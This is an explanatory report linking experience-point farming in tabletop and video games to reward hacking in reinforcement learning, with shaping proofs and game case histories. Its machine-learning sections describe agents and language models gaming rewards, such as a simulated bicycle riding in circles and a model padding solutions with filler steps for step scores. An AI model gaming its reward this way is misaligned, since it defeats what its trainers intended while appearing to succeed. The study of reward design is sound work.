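# Experience points and reward hacking: how players and learning systems game a known measure of progress

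## What are experience points, and what do they stand in for?

A game awards experience points (XP) for certain actions, such as killing a monster or completing a task. The points accumulate from one session to the next. When a character's total passes a threshold, the character gains a level, which usually lets it survive more damage, hit more often or learn new abilities. The rules that turn actions into points, levels, ranks or items make up the game's progression system. Tabletop role-playing games, in which each player runs a character through a long adventure under a human referee, have had such systems since the 1970s, and many video games have copied them.

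The idea reached print in Dungeons & Dragons (D&D). Gygax and Arneson (1974), in *Men & Magic*, the first of the game's three rule booklets, set out a table of thresholds for each type of character. These are the first six levels for a fighter:

| Level | Title | Total XP needed | XP since previous level | Hit dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Veteran | 0 | – | 1 + 1 |
| 2 | Warrior | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
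| 3 | Swordsman | 4,000 | 2,000 | 3 |
| 4 | Hero | 8,000 | 4,000 | 4 |
| 5 | Swashbuckler | 16,000 | 8,000 | 5 + 1 |
| 6 | Myrmidon | 32,000 | 16,000 | 6 |

Hit dice are the six-sided dice a player rolls to find out how much damage the character can take. A sixth-level fighter can take several times as much as a beginner.

Characters earned points by killing monsters and taking treasure. Gods & Monsters' *Rewards and improvement in Dungeons & Dragons* gives the rates as 100 points for each level of the monster and one point for each gold piece's worth of loot. The referee reduced the award if the character's level was higher than the monster's. In the booklet's example, an eighth-level magic-user beats a seventh-level troll that guards 7,000 gold pieces. The full award is 7,000 + 700 = 7,700 points, and the character receives seven eighths of it, or 6,737.5 (the booklet misprints this as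 6,037.5). Beating a stronger monster never raised the award above its full value. Gygax and Arneson also recommended that no single adventure should raise a character by more than one level.

Under these rules, killing weak monsters is a slow way to advance. A first-level monster with no treasure is worth 100 points to a first-level fighter, who needs 20 such kills to reach the next level. The same monster is worth 20 points to a fifth-level fighter, who needs 800 kills. A player with enough patience and a supply of weak monsters can still reach the next level this way.

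### From treasure to kills, quests and practice

Dave Arneson had run an earlier version of the system in his campaign, Blackmoor. Characters earned one point for each hit point of the monsters they killed, and the players rarely saw the sums. *XP Started as One of D&D's Breakthrough Ideas*, by the role-playing blogger DM David, quotes one of the players, Greg Svenson, who remembered that Arneson just told people when they had gone up a level. Arneson thought of experience as practice, so fighters improved by fighting.

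Gary Gygax awarded experience points for gold because the gold was in the dungeon, and exploring the dungeon was the part of the game that players loved. He granted in a later rulebook that clerics should realistically improve by prayer and study, and thieves by casing buildings, but he judged all of this "conducive to boredom". According to DM David's *The fun and realism of unrealistically awarding experience points for gold*, Gygax also doubled the experience needed from one level to the next and raised the treasure on deeper floors to match, so that a cautious party could not advance comfortably by staying on an easy floor. The article also reports that when a fan remarked that the system promoted gaining treasure above all else, Gygax agreed.

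Many players found this unrealistic. Dave Hargrave, who published a rival set of rules in 1977, argued that a thief learns from the robbery itself, no matter how much he steals. D&D's second edition dropped the award for gold in 1989. It kept a printed number for every monster and, in looser terms, invited referees to reward goals and completed adventures. DM David thinks that referees and published adventures mostly ignored the invitation and used the printed numbers. One of his readers disagrees and points to the story awards in that edition's adventures. If DM David is right, it was the referees who neglected the parts of the rule that were harder to count.

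Video games adopted levels almost unchanged. The game designer Raph Koster, in *Do levels suck?* (2005), recalls that Richard Bartle put them into MUD1, an early text-based online world, because they gave players clear and regular feedback on their advancement. Some later games award points mainly for kills, others for finished quests. In the Elder Scrolls series, a skill rises when the character uses it, which is close to Arneson's notion of practice. D&D itself has partly moved away from counting points, and its recent published adventures let characters level up when they reach a milestone in the story. Referees still have to choose what to award XP for, and *Ask Angry* (The Angry GM, 2026) discusses XP for overcoming challenges, gold, goals and milestones.

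### Three uses of XP, and when farming is a failure

Designers have used XP for three purposes, and the history above mixes them freely.

XP can record accomplishment. Koster says pen-and-paper games have levels because the players cooperate, or compete only in parallel, and somebody wants to track how far each has come relative to the others. XP also grants power, as the hit dice in the table show, and it keeps people playing. Koster calls levels a powerful incentive, though he had long disliked the psychological effect of "constantly pushing a lever for another pellet". The image comes from the Skinner box, the cage in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained animals with food. Many critics accuse online game makers of building such boxes on purpose. John Hopson, however, argued in the trade publication Game Developer in 2012 that reward schedules are useful and effective but only a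 small part of human psychology. He added that developers who assumed a reward structure could replace fun generally lost to competitors whose games had both.

*Grinding* is players' word for repeating a routine task for its reward, whether or not the designer intended it. *Enduring Design Challenges in Western Roleplaying Video Games* (2017) gives the standard example, fighting identical enemies over and over for XP, and links it to a mood of just following the game's instructions.

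*Farming*, a narrower term, means harvesting points or goods from a source that renews itself, usually the safest or fastest one available. Software made this much easier because a program will supply another goblin every time, whereas a human referee can decline to. Players are drawn to a source more by how quickly it yields rewards than by the size of any single prize. An example in Game Developer compares a swamp, whose dragons yield 100 points each, with a forest whose wyverns yield 50 but turn up twice as often. Both places yield the same number of points per hour and so attract players equally.

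An *exploit* is a use of a game's rules or bugs to gain an advantage the designer did not intend. It may take a single action, so it need not involve grinding. It need not involve a bug either, because rules that work as written can still produce results the designer did not want. Players often argue over which exploits are cheating, and developers have banned people for some and built others into the game.

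Is farming a failure, then? Take the fifth-level fighter again, and suppose that he does kill his 800 weak monsters. If the designer wants levels to record accomplishment, something has gone wrong. A fighter who braved the deepest dungeon and one who swept out cellars now carry the same number, and nobody can tell them apart by it. (A designer who only wanted to record time spent would have no complaint.)

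For a designer who cares about power, the answer is less clear. The farmed character is as strong as any other at the sixth level, and a player who lacks the skill to beat a hard enemy can keep farming until the character is strong enough. This becomes a problem when characters grow too strong for what the designer has prepared. Mike Mearls, when he was head of D&D, complained that writers of story-driven adventures had to jam in the "correct" number of fights, because later chapters became too hard or too easy if characters levelled at the wrong rate.

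If the aim is to keep people playing, 800 fights take up many evenings, and in a game with a monthly subscription they also bring in money. Some players of such games accuse designers of stretching the grind for that reason, while others enjoy the repetition and find it restful. By this standard, farming fails only when it drives people away. Gygax feared roughly this outcome, in which players would take the safe route because its rewards were good enough, and then find it dull.

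### Goodhart's law

The *true objective* is what the designer wants, and a *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for it. In the best-known statement about proxies, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, warned that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that people have since applied the law so broadly that its meaning is perhaps ambiguous. They add that the American psychologist Donald Campbell arguably made the point first. Campbell had presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974.

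Campbell argued that the more heavily people rely on a number for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it should monitor. In one of his examples, from Texarkana, private contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores stopped measuring what the pupils knew and the teaching got worse. He also cited Soviet factories that made their heaviest nails when planners set targets by weight and their smallest when planners counted nails. Farming experience points can do both kinds of damage, by making a level less informative about the character who holds it and by filling the player's evening with repetitive chores such as clearing a cellar.

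The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) on the auditing of British universities. She drew on a book chapter that Keith Hoskin published the year before.

That sentence fits XP a little awkwardly, because it describes a number that began as a good measure and lost its value when people aimed at it. Gygax's XP was a target from the first day, and he never supposed that a bag of gold measured a wizard's learning. Arneson's hidden sums come closer to a measure that nobody was aiming at, though even his players knew that killing monsters helped. XP does fit the weaker claim in this report's working definition of Goodhart's law, that a measure *tends* to lose its value once people or systems aim at it. A designer picks a rule because points rise with good play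 across the kinds of play the designer has in mind. Players under pressure to gain points then look for other kinds of play that the designer did not consider.

### Rewards in machine learning

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software is called the *agent*, and its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. After each action, the situation changes and a *reward function* returns a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. Training pushes up the expected total of the rewards at successive steps, r₁ + r₂ + …. The designer's true objective affects that total only through the reward function. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward as it brings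 a mug closer to the sink and negative reward if it breaks the mug. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach language models mathematics and coding. In that case, the reward comes from a *grader*, the test, program, model or person that scores the output.

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. Suppose the robot's owner wants a clean house with everything in its place, and the reward function counts visible clutter. The robot can score well by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 real anecdotes of surprising behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers, and many of them are of this kind. The collection is good evidence that such behaviour occurs in many branches of machine learning, but the anecdotes were hand-picked, so they are a poor guide to how often it occurs.

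The game designer corresponds to the trainer, XP to reward, and the player to the learning agent. The fighter in the cellar then looks much like the robot with its full cabinets. The match between player and agent is the most doubtful, because a player can read the rules, get bored, or decide that fighting 800 goblins isn't worthwhile, whereas training shifts an agent's policy towards whatever has earned reward.

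## When does a points system pay more for repetition than for progress?

Players and learning agents often have to choose between many small rewards that arrive soon and one large reward that arrives late. Reinforcement learning usually compares such choices by their *discounted return*. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its face value, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If rₜ is the reward after t steps, the return is

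G = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, each step of waiting takes 1% off a reward's value. This is like playing a game that has a 1% chance of breaking down at every step. (Textbooks usually count the first reward at full value. That would divide every figure in the example below by 0.99 and change no comparison.)

### The quest and the slime

Suppose that a quest pays 100 XP after 50 steps and then ends the game. At the start it is worth

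100 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60.5.

Near the starting point there is also a slime, a weak monster that reappears each time the player kills it. A kill takes 2 steps and pays 3 XP. Farming the slime forever is worth

3 × (0.99² + 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁶ + …) = 3 × 0.9801 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 147.8.

A player who wants the highest discounted XP therefore never starts the quest. Real games have had similar sources. Players of Civilization 3 cut down and replanted forests, and a learning agent in the boat race CoastRunners circled through reappearing targets.

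The slime is worth more than the quest because the player stops earning XP after finishing the quest. The quest yields XP faster, at 2 per step compared with 1.5 for the slime. If the player could repeat the quest forever, it would be worth about 153.2, slightly more than the slime.

Changing the discount factor does not help either. A very impatient player ignores a quest that is 50 steps away, and a very patient one values the endless supply of slimes even more. The quest compares best with the slime when γ is about 0.98, but the slime is still worth twice as much (72.8 against 36.4).

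A smaller award for the slime does help. Killing it once before leaving on the quest delays the quest by 2 steps, which lowers the quest's value from 60.5 to about 59.3. The kill makes up for that loss of 1.2 only if it gives more than about 1.23 XP. The player faces the same choice after every kill, so below that threshold farming is never worthwhile. The designer could also keep the slime's award and raise the quest's reward above about 244 XP.

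The original D&D rule affected this threshold by reducing the award for monsters below the character's level. If the slime counts as a first-level monster, its 3 XP fall to 1.5 for a second-level character and to 1 for a third-level character. The third-level character would do better to leave for the quest.

### What a cap changes

Many designers would instead limit how many times the slime reappears. Suppose it stops after ten kills. Those kills are worth about 26.9, and the player now finishes the quest at step 70, which makes it worth 49.5. The total is 76.4, still more than the 60.5 for going straight to the quest.

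| Plan | Total XP | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Quest at once | 100 | 60.5 |
| 1 slime, then the quest | 103 | 62.2 |
| 10 slimes, then the quest | 130 | 76.4 |
| 100 slimes, then the quest | 400 | 136.1 |
| Slimes forever | no limit | 147.8 |

The cap limits how long the player can spend killing slimes, so the player now finishes the quest. But the threshold is still 1.23 XP and each slime is worth 3 XP, so the player still has a reason to kill as many as the game allows. Caps may work better or worse than this in practice, because real players also get bored and real agents learn imperfectly.

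Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about training in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. A bonus that the agent can collect only once per episode (one run of the task from start to finish) prevents endless accumulation, but it can still change which route the agent prefers. Bonuses available at every step are worse, because they can make it worthwhile to delay the end of the task.

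### The bicycle that went in circles

Trainers can add smaller rewards on the way to the final one, like the reward for the slime, which is called *reward shaping*. They usually do this because the final reward is too rare. An agent that starts with random actions may never complete a quest of 50 steps, and then it has no reward to learn from.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles "with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point", earning reward each time it approached the goal and losing none as it moved away.

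Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on a paper of the same name, illustrates the problem with an agent that moves along a row of positions. The agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and later rewards are not discounted. The trainer then adds a bonus of 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns a net 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. If it does this often enough, it earns more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

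### Potential-based shaping

The paper behind the slides is by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who traced several well-known "bugs" of this kind to the form of the added reward. Their remedy is to give every state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be a rough estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the trainer adds to the ordinary reward R the term

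F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a better state and loses reward when it moves to a worse one, as a hiker gains height going uphill and loses it coming down. Ng and his co-authors proved that, under conditions set out below, the same policies are optimal with R + F as with R alone.

In Klassen's row of positions, let the potentials be 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns 2 points, but a move back now loses 4. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points in total, the same as without any bonus.

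The general proof takes a few lines. Suppose that the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Counting as textbooks do, with the first reward at full value, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)].

Multiply out the brackets. The first contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), which cancel. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last, and mathematicians call such a sum *telescoping*. What remains is

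γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

In a game that never ends, γᴺ shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the first term disappears as long as the potentials are bounded. In a game that does end, it disappears if the final state has a potential of zero. Either way only −Φ(s₀) is left, which the agent can't influence because it depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The best policy remains the best, and as Klassen notes, a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

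This is why an agent can't come out ahead by looping. A loop can still earn shaping reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) warns. Single moves around a loop can earn points, and with discounting so can a whole loop. Suppose a state has a potential of −10 and the discount factor is 0.99. Leaving the state and returning two steps later earns 0.99² × (−10) + 10 ≈ 0.2 points. But the agent already had 10 points of shaping reward to come from that state, and after the loop those 10 points are worth only 9.8. The total is still 10, so the agent has collected part of it early and gained nothing.

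The same rule can apply to the slime. If the world has a potential of 3 while the slime is dead and 0 while it is alive, a kill earns the player 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97 points. When the slime reappears on the next step, the player loses 3 points. Discounted back to the time of the kill, that loss is 2.97 points, which cancels the gain. Repeating the kill therefore gains the player nothing, and each repetition delays the quest.

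The guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this fact, since it uses a model that interprets images to help supply the potentials. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several standard algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with the potentials as its first guesses about the value of each state. Errors do no lasting harm because experience corrects those guesses. The best potential would be the true value of each state, but a trainer who knew those values would have little need to train an agent. For a grid on which moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and his co-authors used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

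### Why ordinary XP lacks this protection

A game that followed the formula would deduct points whenever a monster the player had killed came back. Ordinary XP systems award points for the kill and deduct none when the monster returns. When the slime reappears, the game world is back in its earlier state, but the player has 3 XP more than before.

XP is already a difference, the character's total after the kill minus the total before it. Without discounting, these differences also telescope to the final total minus the starting total, but farming raises the final total without limit. To fit the theorem, the total would have to be bounded in an endless game, or return to zero when the game ends, and players would not accept that reset for long.

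The theorem also guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy under the ordinary reward R. In the repaired example, the trainer moved the slime's points out of R and into the shaping term. If R still included 3 XP for every slime, farming would be the best policy with or without shaping.

Raw bonuses don't always lead to farming, and many do no harm. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, only potential-based bonuses are guaranteed not to produce a worse policy. Any other kind can do so in some environment, but not necessarily in the one at hand. Wang and colleagues had a language model write shaping rewards, with no requirement to use potentials, for a small puzzle in which an agent finds a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. The agent succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without shaping and in 97.6% after the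 language model had revised its rewards in response to training results. Some of the language model's first attempts had failed because the agent could pile up bonuses without finishing the puzzle.

### What the theorem needs

The potential of the final state matters most in practice, because most training runs consist of episodes that end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of how this potential can mislead an agent. From a state with a potential of 0, the agent can move to one of two final states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the shaped reward is 990 for the first and 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 for the second, so the agent learns to choose the state that gives no reward. The same happens for any γ above 10/99, or about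 0.1.

The cause is the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which is left over from the telescoping sum and depends on where the agent ends up, and therefore on what it does. Grześ solves this by setting the potential of the last state to zero. Withholding the shaping reward on the last move isn't enough, since the same imbalance can arise one move earlier. The condition also covers episodes that a trainer cuts off after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agent is in. In the slime example, a player who ends the game just after a kill loses the 3 points.

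The shaping term must also use the same discount factor as the return, a condition that *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states together with the one on final potentials. If a trainer leaves γ out and uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), a kill adds 3 points, and the slime's reappearance one step later subtracts 3 points, which discounting reduces to 2.97. Each cycle then yields a net gain of 0.03 points, which is a hundredth of the original incentive to loop.

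Without discounting, Klassen's version of the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state, after which the agent can earn no more reward. Otherwise an agent could circle forever, and its total reward might never converge to a number that can be compared with another policy's.

The potentials may change during training, provided that each shaping reward uses the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and the new state's potential at the time the agent arrived. Many algorithms store past moves and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma points out that if the trainer updates only one of the two potentials in a stored reward, the terms no longer cancel and the proof no longer holds.

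Even when every condition holds, the result only concerns which policies are best, and an agent may still take a very long time to find one. In theory, adding the same constant to all potentials should make no difference, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments with neural networks in which it measurably changed how well shaping worked.

### Step rewards for language models

The same arithmetic also appears in the training of language models. When a model solves a mathematics problem in writing, a trainer can reward only the final answer or also give points for each step of the reasoning. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried the second method with a small model. A separate grader scored each step, and the trainer added up the scores.

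The model learned to write more and more steps. In one solution, it worked through the problem in steps that each scored above 0.9, then added steps containing only the word "ready", the word "nothing" or an emoji. These scored only 0.1 or 0.2 each, but the model could add any number of them, and the solution's total reached 146.42. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of a standard set of test problems. It solved 30.6% after training that rewarded only correct answers, and 11.2% after one pass through the training data with step scores added.

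One repair rewarded each step with the difference between its score and the next step's. These differences add up to the first step's score, however many steps follow. With this change, accuracy recovered to 30.7%. Also capping each step's score, so that good steps received no points and bad ones lost points, raised it to 31.4%. Rewarding answers alone gave 30.6%, so the repairs removed the damage that the step scores had done, but on this model the step scores themselves added little.

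Other papers handle the problem differently. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps, and subtracts 0.3 points from solutions that loop without reaching the answer. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that rewarding a model directly for actions such as checking or revising its work can favour unnecessary actions. *Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum of the step scores with their minimum, so that an extra step can never raise the overall score. Its experiments still produced other kinds of reward hacking. Under one way of comparing solutions, the model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step.

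Some researchers deliberately break the rule that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode, because under that rule every episode that misses the goal earns the same total, no matter how close the agent came (*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, 2023). This is a serious drawback for methods that learn by comparing the totals of several attempts at one task. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, calculate that a model with a 5% chance of success will fail all eight of its attempts 66% of the time, leaving no difference between them to learn from.

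Hu and colleagues therefore score a model's progress on long computer tasks from 0 to 1 and add a quarter of each change in that score to the model's reward. Completing and submitting the task earns another 1 point. Progress starts at zero and falls when the model destroys finished work, so the progress rewards add up to a quarter of the final score, and undoing and redoing the same work earns nothing extra. A successful attempt earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25. The researchers acknowledge that this still changes the objective. A model that sometimes finishes can earn less than one that never does. Always getting 90% of the way without finishing earns 0.225 per attempt, while finishing 17% of the time and otherwise making no progress earns about 0.213 on average.

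## How have players farmed progression systems?

In *Water Finds a Crack* (Game Developer, 2011), the designer Soren Johnson argued that many players treat a game as a puzzle about getting the most reward for the least risk. His team on the Civilization strategy games had a saying, "water finds a crack", which meant that players would find any hole in the rules and use it repeatedly. Designers seldom saw the holes in advance. After a game's release, thousands of players experimented and shared what worked online, and they often came to understand the rules better than the designers did.

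Johnson chose most of his examples because something had gone wrong, and reporters tend to write about a farm once it has become news. Their accounts are good evidence of how a particular rule failed, but they don't reliably show how common farming is, since few people write about progression systems that players used as intended.

### Rewards for every repetition

In Civilization 3, a worker who cuts down a forest gives the nearest city 10 hammers, the game's unit of production. The designers presumably meant this as a one-off boost, though Johnson doesn't say so. A later technology lets workers plant new forests. Neither rule does much harm alone, but together they reward players for having workers repeatedly plant and cut down forests on every tile. Each cycle gives the city another 10 hammers and leaves the land as it was, much like killing a slime that keeps reappearing. Johnson writes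 that this "lumberjacking" was so tedious that it took the fun out of the game for people who wanted to play as well as they could.

His other example comes from Morrowind, an Elder Scrolls game in which skills rise with use. This should make characters good at whatever their players like doing, but skills rise whether or not using them achieves anything. Running into a wall raises Athletics, and jumping on the spot raises Acrobatics. Johnson says that many players couldn't stop themselves from spending hours on this.

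Johnson explains the attraction as a trade of time for safety. Unlike a monster, a wall can't kill the character, so players drift towards it even though progress there is slow. In terms of the discounted return, they act as if γ were very close to 1, so that delay barely reduces a reward's value. They therefore prefer a small, safe reward that keeps coming to a large, risky one. Johnson thinks they undervalue their own time. The easy rewards feel good at first, but the fun per minute falls until the game feels like a grind.

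Some players enjoy jumping for points, however. Lewis (2025), in *Getting Started in The Elder Scrolls IV*, collected advice from developers of the remastered Oblivion, the game that followed Morrowind. One of them, the engineer Alexandre Lecomte, likes to "jump a ton" to raise his Acrobatics while he explores, and looks forward to leaping from roof to roof at higher levels. This is promotional material, so its contributors were unlikely to criticize the game, but Lecomte describes enjoying the same action that Johnson calls mindless. The Acrobatics score rises either way, so a designer can't tell from it whether a player enjoyed the jumping.

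### Can players ignore an exploit?

Johnson also claims that a player who discovers an exploit can never again play without using it, because "the knowledge cannot be ignored or forgotten". He had watched Civilization players cover the map with tiny cities. They knew they were breaking the game but often could not stop.

Two readers who commented on the column described exploits they had found. One discovered that a certain faction's aircraft in the strategy game Alpha Centauri could stay in the air forever and starve rival cities by wrecking their farms. After that, the reader basically couldn't play the faction. The other found a way to harvest armour in Ultima VII, a role-playing game from the 1990s. The reader would scatter caltrops in the path of a patrolling guard, kill him with one blow out of sight of a nearby farmer, take his chainmail, walk three screens away and come back to find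 a new guard. This reader felt small pangs of guilt, but stopped mainly after realising that the exploit was spoiling the game for them.

So Johnson's claim is too strong if he means that players can't stop. It is more plausible if he means that stopping is a handicap, which a player who knows the trick has to choose again every time. The handicap has a real effect in multiplayer games. Johnson says that Civilization players who chose not to micromanage every city's output always fell behind those who did.

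Boredom does not always stop players from relying on a tedious tactic. In *Thwarting Boring Tactics*, Matthew Gallant, a game designer who has worked on combat at the studio Naughty Dog, draws partly on his own habits to examine this problem. When he played the stealth game Dishonored, he reloaded a saved game whenever a plan went wrong, until he had a nearly perfect run. He finished without using the dozens of combat tools the designers had made. Later he played Deathloop, a game by the same company that allows saving only between levels. He had to improvise when his plans failed, and he had a lot of fun.

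Gallant argues that people settle into a way of playing that suits how they see themselves and what the game seems to encourage. In Dishonored, he wanted the good ending, the game rated bloodless missions more highly, and he liked to think of himself as a good person. His way of playing didn't feel like a mistake at the time, and he still calls it challenging and rewarding in its own way. This is hard to reconcile with Johnson's description of players who know they are spoiling their fun and can't stop, though both kinds of player probably exist. Gallant's case suggests that a player may be content with a repetitive tactic and still prefer something else once the game no longer allows it.

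Johnson warns designers against removing every exploit. In Super Mario Bros., a player can bounce a turtle shell repeatedly against a staircase of blocks to collect a long string of extra lives. Johnson says the developers included this on purpose. If so, it is still farming but not strictly an exploit. It takes a little dexterity and not much time, and the extra lives help a struggling player see the rest of the game. Johnson judges a trick by whether it crowds out other ways to play or turns into an endless grind. The shell trick does neither, but the for ​ests of Civilization 3 lead to at least an endless grind.

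### Practising the wrong skills

The original Oblivion (2006) rewarded a more roundabout kind of grinding. Players picked a class, such as thief, whose major skills were supposed to define how the character played. Raising those skills triggered a new level, which gave the player points to spend on attributes such as Endurance. The number of points depended on how many skills had gone up since the last level. Enemies also grew stronger as the character's level rose.

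In the original Oblivion, a thief who spent the day sneaking and picking locks levelled up quickly with few points to spend, and could then lose to ordinary bandits who had been easy before. PC Gamer's *Praise the Nine, Oblivion Remastered doesn't make you grind your minor skills* describes the remedy, which was to spend half the time wearing heavy armour and fighting with hammers. These were minor skills for a thief, so using them added points without bringing the next level closer.

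Players turned this into a method called efficient leveling. The guide at UESP, a fan-written encyclopedia of the series, recommends planning from the start of the game so that every level adds 5 points to each of three attributes. It also advises players to find the best equipment available at their current level before advancing. These players delayed levels, which are normally the reason to pursue XP, because a badly timed level left the character weaker than its enemies.

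The 2025 remaster of *Oblivion* gives 12 attribute points at every level, no matter which skills the player has raised. All skills now count towards the next level, although minor ones contribute 12.5% less, according to UESP's *Oblivion:Remastered Leveling*. A perfectly planned level in the old game gave 15 points, so the most careful planners now get three fewer, while the thief no longer loses points by picking locks. Skills still rise with use, so Lecomte can still train by jumping.

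According to UESP, the change was a response to problems with the old system, and PC Gamer's writer was certain what those problems were. Bethesda's *Extended Look at The Elder Scrolls IV* is vaguer, saying only that the new system draws on Oblivion and its successor Skyrim to offer the best of both. PC Gamer also claims, without giving figures, that the old system was the first thing most players removed with mods (unofficial modifications made by fans). If that is even roughly right, many players preferred changing the system to farming it.

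### Rewards for being there

Valve's team shooter Team Fortress 2 originally gave players new weapons for achievements, such as killing a certain number of opponents in a certain way. Players staged these feats outside normal play or used other software to fake them. In 2009 Valve began giving out items at random based on time played. According to Team Fortress Wiki's *Item drop system*, the change was meant to make the growing stock of items easier to get and end the need to farm achievements. Kotaku's *Valve Rethinking Team Fortress 2 Item Drops* quotes Valve's Robin Walker as saying that new players would also no longer have to grind for items or face too many choices at once.

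Valve looked at how long people played Team Fortress 2 each day and set the item rate so that most would own around 20 items after a couple of weeks, as its developer Erik Johnson explained in Shacknews' *Valve Explains New Team Fortress 2 Unlock System*. Anyone who played a lot would get items much faster.

Time in the game is easy to count and hard to inflate by staging feats, but it is also very easy to accumulate without playing. Players left the game running while they did something else, which they called idling, and some used outside programs that collected items for them.

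On 2 September 2009, Valve announced that it would delete every Team Fortress 2 item earned with an idling program. Shacknews' *Valve Punishes Team Fortress 2 Idlers, Rewards Legit Players with Free Hat* reports that everyone else would receive a hat for their character. A forum copy of the announcement, *Team Fortress 2 Idler program punishment* (2009), adds that anyone caught using such a program in future would lose all their items. This time, Valve let idlers keep the items they had earned honestly because it had no policy before.

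Valve put the share of affected players at about 4.5%. Developers rarely publish such figures, and this one covers only players whom Valve caught using outside programs. It excludes those who left the ordinary game running overnight, so the total share who idled was probably higher.

Valve then spent several years trying to define what counted as playing. In 2010 it made the drops more regular and capped the weekly playing time that could earn them, a change that Kotaku's *Team Fortress 2 Tweaks the Drop System* linked to the hope of discouraging idlers. In July 2013 it began requiring players to accept each item before receiving another. Its post *An Active Solution to an Idle Threat* defines players as "actively playing" when they are connected to a server with Valve's anti-cheat protection, answer the item notices without outside help, run only one copy of the game and don't run it in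 text mode.

A player could meet all four of those conditions without firing a shot, by sitting at the computer with a book and clicking on each notice. According to the post, Valve won't ban players just for idling. The rule now measured whether somebody was near the computer, rather than just whether the game was running, which was closer to what Valve wanted but still some way from it.

### The cave in Destiny

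Bungie released the online shooter Destiny in September 2014. Beyond level 20, characters could advance only by finding better equipment, so loot served the same purpose as XP in other games. The designers wanted players to earn loot in difficult missions, but within weeks players were gathering on a hillside to shoot into a hole for it. *The Loot Cave* (Gallant, 2014) describes this method, which depended on several of the game's rules in combination.

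Weak monsters appeared deep inside a cave and ran out towards a nearby hill, ignoring gunfire. To stop monsters from appearing in front of people, the game blocked new arrivals whenever a player stood too close, but it didn't check whether a player could see the spot. Players with long-range rifles could therefore stand far enough away for monsters to keep coming and shoot them as they appeared. Each monster returned 6 seconds after it died, and any enemy, however weak, could drop one of the game's legendary items.

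The first D&D rules reduced the reward when a strong character beat a weak monster. Destiny's loot instead scaled to the player who collected it, as Digital Trends noted, so a powerful character lost nothing by shooting the weakest enemies available.

The farm needed at least two strong players who kept firing. Any monster that escaped from the cave ran to its usual post and left fewer to appear inside, so a single player pausing to reload could slow the farm down. Gallant thinks Bungie failed to foresee the farm because it relied on strangers working together without discussing it. GameSpot's *Destiny's Treasure Cave Shut Down by Bungie* calls the cave the most popular and efficient source of loot in the game.

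In *Bungie Kills Destiny 'Treasure Cave' In Latest Patch*, Futter (2014) describes spending about an hour in the cave on its last night and calls it "mind-numbing". Bungie's developers praised the herding of players into a firing line, the rush to grab the loot and the speed with which the community had organised itself, but said that shooting at a black hole for hours "isn't our dream for how Destiny is played". Farming the cave was sociable, as the game's activities were meant to be, but it involved very little play.

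On 25 September, Bungie raised the delay before monsters returned to the cave from 6 seconds to 40 (*Patch Note Archive*, 2014). This cut the maximum kills per minute from each monster's spawn point from 10 to 1.5, a drop of 85%. Bungie also raised the delay to 40 seconds for caves in four other areas, where it had been 10 or 20 seconds.

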